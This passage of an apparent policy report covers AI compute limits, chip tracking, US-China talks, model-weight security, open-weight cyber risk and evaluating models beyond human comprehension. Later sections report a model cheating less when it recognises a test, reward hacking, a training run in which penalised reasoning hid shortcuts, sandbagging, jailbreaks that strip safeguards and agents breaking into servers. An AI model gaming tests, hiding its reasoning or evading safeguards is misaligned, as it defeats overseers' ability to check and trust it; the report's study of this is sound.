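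*The Closing Window* therefore proposes restricting research into more efficient training, and argues that governments need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. If the restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold fall would take about 11 years instead of 4. But enforcing them would mean tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Monitoring researchers would also achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

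Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and that people will get around any single point of control. The table supports this. A compute limit will probably work for a few years at best, so it is a poor basis for permanent safety. But if chips are only a temporary chokepoint, that is also a reason to start tracking them soon, because the same controls will achieve less in five years.

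### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could make it much harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or more ability from inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
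| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways of defeating chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

"Catastrophically dangerous" here includes a model that could do little direct harm but could substantially help to build one that would do catastrophic harm. Once such a model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, because someone might run it on only a few chips and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

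By this definition, the time left may be short, since Anthropic already considers its own threshold for automated research met. If a model that can substantially help build a dangerous successor is a year away, a chip-tracking system that takes three years to build will arrive too late for its main purpose. It could still help slow the development of later models and limit how many copies of a dangerous model can run at once.

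The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. *The Closing Window* rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse in its table, but its text suggests that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. It also rates states' refusal of inspections as reversible, which seems optimistic, since governments have gone more than fifty years without agreeing on inspections for biological weapons.

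The paper recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That argument would have applied equally well ten years ago, and would apply equally well if the danger were decades away, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend this year. The consequences of being wrong are a better guide. A chip register is fairly cheap and a government could close it if it proved useless, whereas a ban on large training runs would give up a great deal if the danger were small. Amodei, who opposes a pause, argues that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, but someone who agrees with him could still support the register.

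### Chip location and export law in the United States

Congress is close to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have a security mechanism before export, and require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The defense bill nearly always passes, and its final text was due in December.

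The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism, and lets it choose between pings, periodic inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes two sensible complaints in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The first is that inspections should come at random or with very little notice, because an owner who expects a visit can move the chips. The second is that a year is a long time, since if the bill became law in December 2026, companies could go on exporting chips without a mechanism until December 2027.

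The delay may be hard to avoid. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines near-term methods as ones officials could introduce in about a year. The Commerce Department could shorten the delay by starting with the newest chips and writing its technical standards while Congress is still debating.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement the rules. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to journalists' questions, but his account fits what CSET and IAPS found. Congress could settle the matter by asking Nvidia to testify.

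Someone also has to act on the results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. When a ping shows a chip in the wrong country, an investigator still has to find out who moved it. Without more investigators, BIS would mostly use additional location data to identify missing chips that it couldn't investigate.

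Export controls have changed several times. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the H200, a step below the company's best. On November 19, a new rule took effect for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration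 had never enforced.

This partly answers the objection that a chip's location is weak evidence of its use, because data centers now have to know more about their customers. The threshold for "significant" computing power is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days, but at the slower rate of progress, in less than four years it would be enough to match such a model. The threshold would then need to come down, and BIS would have many more data centers to check.

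American law also provides no way to count chips that China designs and makes for itself. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the decision to sell H200s helps Chinese companies in the short term but does not seem to have slowed China's effort to replace American chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and said he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, there is still time to agree on how to count chips from Chinese factories before those factories produce competitive chips in large numbers, but inspectors would need China's permission to enter them.

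A tracking system built to catch Chinese smugglers would be a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China. If American officials run the servers and hold the keys, Chinese officials have no reason to believe what the system shows about chips in the United States. Engineers could design the pings so that servers in both countries can check the same chip. Doing this now would be much cheaper than replacing a one-sided system later.

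### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China have started talking about AI, but not yet about limits on it. On September 20 Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Five days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an almost identical statement from China's State Council, which uses the term AI in place of the White House's "super intelligence".

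Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other. A government can also pass on only what it knows, so no hotline could have carried a warning of the Medicare breach before OpenAI noticed it. The channel would be more useful if both countries required their own companies to monitor their agents and report serious incidents quickly.

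Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced their agreement that AI should not start major military operations without a human involved. The principle is worthwhile but would be very hard to verify, because a rival can see that a missile was launched but not whether a person or a program decided to launch it. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

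In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. These aims conflict to some extent, because China has less reason to accept a limit that would preserve an American lead, and the United States has less reason to accept a limit if it thinks it can win.

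Even if both countries preferred a joint limit, they might not keep to it without inspections. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each country and a race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets −5. Each would rather hold back if it knew the other would too. But if a country thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. Two countries that are each 80 percent sure of the other would therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. A hotline does little to raise *p*, since a government that is cheating can choose not to call. Inspections could raise *p* if each country thinks the other would have trouble fooling the inspectors.

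### What the START treaties do and do not show

*The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons, as some precedent for intrusive inspections between rivals. The two countries signed the first in 1991. They exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, gave missiles identifying numbers and inspected each other's bases. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it. The proposal to count AI chips at the factory closely resembles this arrangement, which shows that states can agree to inspections despite deep distrust.

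Missiles were much easier to verify than AI chips, however. Each side had a few thousand large weapons with no civilian use, many in silos that satellites could photograph. AI chips number in the millions, fit in a suitcase, and mostly belong to companies that use them for ordinary business. START inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, but inspectors checking a training run may need to examine code and data worth billions of dollars, which is why so much of the research on AI verification concerns confidentiality.

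An AI agreement would also have to detect smaller violations than the nuclear agreements did. When both countries had thousands of warheads, hiding a few more would not have changed much, but one secret training run could matter a great deal if it produced a model that could automate research. A given AI ability also becomes easier to build each year, which was not true of warheads.

Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent because it developed slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, agreed to limit some of their nuclear missiles in 1972, and began inspecting each other's missile sites only in 1988, under a separate treaty. The START talks lasted from 1982 to 1991. Over nine years, even the slower rate of progress would reduce the compute needed for a given AI ability almost 20,000-fold, so any limit negotiators had in mind at the start would be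 useless by the end. The treaties could also stop working quickly. Inspections under the last one, New START, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

World leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today, as *The Closing Window* concedes. A crisis could change their minds. Baker and colleagues point to the quick international cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. But a crisis would not solve the technical problems in monitoring chips. Baker and colleagues recommend funding the research now, testing the devices with willing companies, and paying experts to break them. The United States and China could each begin this work without the other's consent. Inspectors from both countries would be more likely to trust equipment that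 their own experts had tried to fool.

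## Securing model weights and deciding on open release

Model weights are much easier to hide than large groups of chips. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original, and nobody can reliably get it back. Copying can therefore reduce *r*, the chance of a late fix in the earlier worked example, from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within hours.

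### Deleting a model

A developer can delete a dangerous model but can't prove to outsiders that it has done so. Training leaves copies in many places because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and saves snapshots of the weights during training. An inspector could watch engineers wipe a thousand drives and still not know whether another drive held a copy. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help but would not prove that every copy was gone, since a developer can extract a copy from its own machines much more easily than an outside thief can. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

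The difficulty of proving that a model has been deleted is a serious obstacle to agreements between states. If the United States and China agreed to destroy a model, each would have to assume that the other might have kept a copy, and would want to monitor any chips that could run it. A leak to a small group is a little easier to contain because the authorities might reach everyone involved, but they would struggle to show that nobody had passed the weights on. The important decisions therefore come earlier, when a developer chooses whether to train a model, how well to guard its weights and whether to publish them.

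### Five levels of weight security

A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a policy research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues considered 38 distinct kinds of attack and judged which attackers could carry out each one.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
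| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states |

Much of the protection at the lower levels is ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights, storing them on closely watched systems, limiting who can reach them and paying outsiders to test the defenses. The top levels require much more, including isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. A company can't add these in the week after a test finds a dangerous ability.

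In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. Her estimate is rough because companies don't publish this information. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which has been building prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. It also reports that security teams are trying not to slow down development, which probably makes the security work take longer.

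No developer has publicly shown that it has reached SL5, so how long it takes to get there is a guess. If each remaining level took one to two years, a company at SL3 today would need two to four years. Anthropic recommends roughly SL5 for automated research, but had not committed to reaching it when it declared that the automated research threshold had been met. A company that wants SL5 in place before a threshold is crossed has to start several years ahead, when it may not know whether it will need that level of security.

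### How far behind open models are

Good security delays the spread of an ability only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on a broad index. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found a similar lag, averaging four months, in the first part of 2026.

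The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released during most of 2025.

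These figures could understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had kept private. Defenders can use that extra time only if the developer warns them.

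The table shows how much time these lags would leave if work on each defense began on the day the first closed model came out.

| What has to be ready | Time needed | If open models are 3 months behind | If they are 6 to 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch for one serious software flaw | 2 weeks | 2.5 months to spare | About 6 months to spare |
| The software industry's usual period for fixing a flaw before disclosing it | 3 months | Nothing to spare | 3 to 4 months to spare |
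| A rule requiring location checks on exported chips | 1 year | 9 months late | 5 to 6 months late |
| A new inspectorate | 2 years | 21 months late | 17 to 18 months late |

Only the software repairs arrive in time, and hacking is unusually favorable to defenders because they can use the same model to find the flaws. Defending against biological weapons might mean developing a new vaccine or improving air filtration in thousands of buildings, which would take far longer than six months. Open models may also catch up with closed ones at least as quickly in biology as in hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports findings by SaferAI, a nonprofit, that GLM-5.3's predecessor was only a few months behind closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. The predecessor also refused none of SaferAI's potentially dangerous biology tasks.

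SL5 can be worth the money even though the lag is short. A thief would gain only a few months over someone who waited for a free download, but defenders need those months. A state that stole a model capable of automating research could also use that time to build a stronger one. The thief's lead would be longer if the developer had not yet released the stolen model. If governments managed to limit open release, theft would become the main way dangerous abilities spread, and security would matter more.

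### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test so far of using the lag to prepare began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so it gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, to let them repair important software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the early partners.

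The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first month, says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

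After a month, maintainers had fixed about 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. Most were still within the usual 90-day window, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but it also acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better, using a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

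Whether Mythos Preview was special enough to justify all this depends on which ability one measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Discoveries rose sharply after April, but so did spending, since Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

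This suggests that much of the defensive work could have started earlier. If older models were already good at finding flaws, companies and governments could have paid for large-scale scanning in 2025, before any model was so good at exploiting the flaws it found. Recruiting and paying more open-source maintainers would also have helped, even if Mythos Preview had never appeared.

Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but this gave less extra time than one might expect. On the old trend, closed models would have reached its level in about November 2026, and open models six or seven months later, in the middle of 2027. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3 after only about five months. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410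 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but planners should still not assume that a surprising jump will take long to copy.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. Even good safeguards would not have lasted on GLM-5.3, because people with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

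Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after the weights were released, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally supports them, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. By the end of the month, Lambert was less comfortable. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", which Lambert sees as the moment when the risks of AI hacking started to materialize. But vulnerabilities can be disclosed without being exploited, and defenders using closed models find them too, so the wave is weak evidence of how much harm open weights have done.

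*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 could attack six recent Firefox releases by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive the update, and the two weeks that the table lists for a patch are only part of the time needed.

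### The case for open weights

Open weights have large benefits that closed models can't fully match. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. More people can also look for a model's faults when they don't need the developer's permission. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both solved reliably.

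Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the company whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into, has defended itself with an open model. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

Another argument for open release is that if only a few companies can run the best models, they decide who may use them and on what terms. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The article also describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as wanting more American open models and Anthropic's chief executive as favoring caution. Both positions suit their companies, since people who run open models need chips, which Nvidia sells, and people who can't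 get open models may pay for Anthropic's Claude.

These benefits are strongest for models below any dangerous threshold, which include nearly all models. The argument against release is strong only for the first open model to cross a threshold. A second model with the same abilities adds much less danger, because attackers can already use the first.

A country acting alone can't do much about that first release. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. On Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American ban today would deprive attackers of very little while doing considerable harm to American researchers and businesses. Even a few months of restricting Mythos gave defenders time to find thousands of flaws, but restricting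 closed models can't achieve much more than that. Uren (2026) therefore goes only a little too far in arguing that progress in open models has made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

### Staged release

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to trusted defenders, then to customers through the company's servers, and finally as weights that anyone can download. The developer can stop at any point before the last stage.

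Chinese developers already delay the release of weights for short periods. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so a delay of that length is far too short for checking and repairing thousands.

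A 90-day stage would match the software industry's usual period for fixing flaws. If every open developer observed it for every model, the closed companies' overall lead would grow from about three months to nearly six, as supporters of open models fear. The delay would also hurt researchers and small companies. Applying the wait only to the first open model past each threshold would avoid most of this harm.

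If the developer chooses the early partners, it will probably favor large companies that are also its customers, while volunteers who maintain essential software have to wait. A public body could choose the partners instead and include independent researchers, who could study the weights on secure computers before release. This would give open-model supporters some of the scrutiny they want, though not the freedom to run or change a model without permission.

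Staged release works reasonably well for hacking, where defenders can make progress during the wait. It helps much less with biological weapons or automated research, because 90 days would not produce a defense against either. For those abilities, someone needs the authority to refuse the final stage, and the developer has to accept this before it builds the model and promises customers the weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models excludes open ones.

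A rule on first releases would need China's agreement to have much effect. It would be narrower than a limit on training, and inspectors would not have to enter data centers, because anyone can see when a company publishes its weights. Z.ai has publicly accepted that a model with strong hacking abilities should go to defenders first, so the two governments could start by negotiating how long defenders should have it before others do.

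## Testing systems that know more than their examiners

Staged release, emergency stops and company thresholds all depend on someone knowing what a model can do. Examiners have usually found out by setting tasks whose answers they knew or could recognize, which worked while models were weaker than the people testing them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the next stage the "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers, judge a whole answer, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Any one of these failures makes ordinary benchmarks uninformative.

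In mathematics, AI systems took about five years to go from school arithmetic to open research problems. Models needed roughly three years to pass 90 percent on a set of school arithmetic problems published in 2021. By 2025, a newly released model could score 93 percent on that year's AIME, a hard competition for school students. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 40 percent of FrontierMath's main problems, which can take experts days. The next year, AI systems were settling open problems, for which examiners had no answer key.

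### Where expert judgment runs out

Even a good test can show only that a model has at least a certain ability. If the model fails, the examiner may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may not have tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds a formal argument based on what each examiner can tell apart. If two plans for a safety experiment differ only in a flaw the examiner can't see, she has to give both the same grade, however long she studies them. A second examiner helps only by noticing things the first one misses, so a mixed panel may be more useful than one slightly better examiner.

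Experts also disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. The researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53 percent at first. It rose to 68 percent, counting only confident ratings, after they discussed their disagreements in pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

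The final benchmark kept 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores. Human agreement on these is an estimated 77 percent, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels on 60 percent. Most models did little better than chance, most likely because their judgment is still poor. But a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. As models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a low score reflects poor judgment or judgment better than the researchers'.

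### When a model recognizes the test

An examiner also needs the model to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

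This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model. But it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap, so part of its apparent improvement in honesty seems to come from recognizing traps.

OpenAI also reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. Evaluators can check for this by comparing test results with logs of real use, which is another reason to keep the logs. This works for cheating at code, but not for help with biological weapons, where waiting for evidence from real use would be too dangerous. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical and biological risks includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

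### Work that people can check without trusting its author

Some work can be checked no matter how capable its author is. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, the author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof, and a fairly small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The same rules apply whether the author is a professor or a model trying to deceive the reader.

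On November 24, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n*^2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this contradicts a long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply the tables almost as fast as they can write down the entries. People would have had good reason to doubt a machine's 111-page argument for such a surprising result. Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 592 modules of the Lean proof and ran them through two separate checkers, which both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). OpenAI had published the faster method itself in October, and Shpilka (2026) worked through its mathematics by hand in *Exposition of OpenAI’s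 Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

People can check a proof without understanding all of it. The November paper also contained an important result about Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had noticed this result, and two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication. OpenAI's Lean code stated the relevant step for a different kind of network, so Go Check Yourself had to write another formal proof to establish it for circuits.

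Someone still has to confirm that a theorem proved in code is the one people care about. Anthropic's lattice cryptography results of November 30 came with proofs checked in Lean, as The Record reported. The proofs didn't settle whether the encryption standards now in use were safe. A panel of cryptographers had to work that out, and found that the new attack does not break the US standards. There may also soon be more proofs than people can interpret. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many formalized in Lean.

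Most of what a regulator needs to know has no formal statement. Nobody can write "this model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe" in a proof language such as Lean without first defining help, catastrophe and everything a user might try. A policy forecast is easier to score, but only after the event. If a model predicts that a rule will prevent accidents for ten years, the examiner has to wait ten years or trust the model's reasons.

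For work in between, Marro and colleagues have other models look for specific errors, such as a counterexample or a failing test case, and people judge only the alleged error. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer could still be wrong if nobody finds one. Marro and colleagues tested this method on mathematics, and it would only partly suit safety arguments. METR used much the same approach when it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. But the most serious flaw in a safety argument may be a danger it never mentions, which would not appear as an error in any line of the text.

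| Work by an AI system | What an examiner can do | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Run independent checkers | Whether the formal theorem means what people think |
| Faster code | Run it and time it | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Long informal proof | Judge specific alleged errors | Errors that nobody found |
| Policy forecast | Compare it with events, years later | Nearly everything until then |
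| Safety argument | Check its records and calculations | Whether it covers every serious danger |

A government could use this distinction to decide which AI advice to rely on. For example, it could accept a machine-written proof that security software meets its specification well before it accepts a machine-written argument that a new model is safe to release.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

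When nobody can check a model's work directly, its written reasoning is one of the few other sources of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, tested how much that reasoning helps by having GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read what a frontier model wrote while programming. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, and caught far more of it than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. This is very useful to an examiner who knows less than the system, because recognizing a stated plan to cheat takes less skill than finding the cheating in thousands of lines of code.

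Developers can lose this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, measured by how often related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

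Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts over some period at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26 percent rise in signs of shortcuts reflects the true number, it would have taken 1,260 over an equally long period at the end, about 459 of them silently. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while hidden shortcuts quadrupled. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

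Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why. Other developers could adopt the same norm today with few drawbacks. If customers would find some of the reasoning unpleasant or confusing, a developer can show them a summary.

The norm against penalizing a model's reasoning will be harder to adopt once developers have a strong reason to break it, so they should settle it beforehand. Suppose a developer finds, a week before release, that its new model is planning shortcuts. Penalizing those plans would improve the monitoring results and let the product ship on time. Competition adds to the temptation, because a company that leaves the reasoning alone may look worse than a rival that doesn't.

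A norm adopted late also can't easily repair the damage. After such training, an examiner may be unable to tell whether the model has stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them. The developer could return to an earlier copy and train it again, but only if it had kept one and knew that something was wrong. Later models trained on this one's output might also inherit the problem.

Google broke its own rule by mistake, so a developer's promise is not enough. Developers should record which parts of a model's output each reward could depend on, and auditors with legal access could then check the records. Tests of how well a model can control its own reasoning also have to be ready early. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

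Readable reasoning was never a complete record. Even at the start of Google's run, about one in nine of the model's shortcuts did not appear in its reasoning. A clean transcript is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, though an incriminating one is strong evidence that there is.

### Human results for comparison

Examiners also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design AI research experiments and interpret the results. Each participant, human or model, proposed experiments to the same AI programmer, which carried them out. The budget was 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

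Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it would have needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the trend held for another year, the ratio would be about 37, and a model would match the expert's final result after roughly one hour. The ratio would then be a poor measure of further progress, because it depends on how soon a model reaches the expert's score, not on how far the model exceeds it. Jaffe and Sherburn already compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, which was close enough to the experts for the result to be converted into human units.

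A developer could keep an old model and test it against people in 2030, but by then few researchers might still be used to designing experiments without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) already compares people using one model with people using another. In this pilot, participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Learning how much faster the Fable 5 group was than unaided researchers would also require measuring the gain from Opus 4.6, while some researchers still work well without it.

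Human results can also change what a finding means. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the tested models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a truly invented component. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Without the human data, a regulator might have seen this as a serious limitation of AI and concluded that people were still well ahead.

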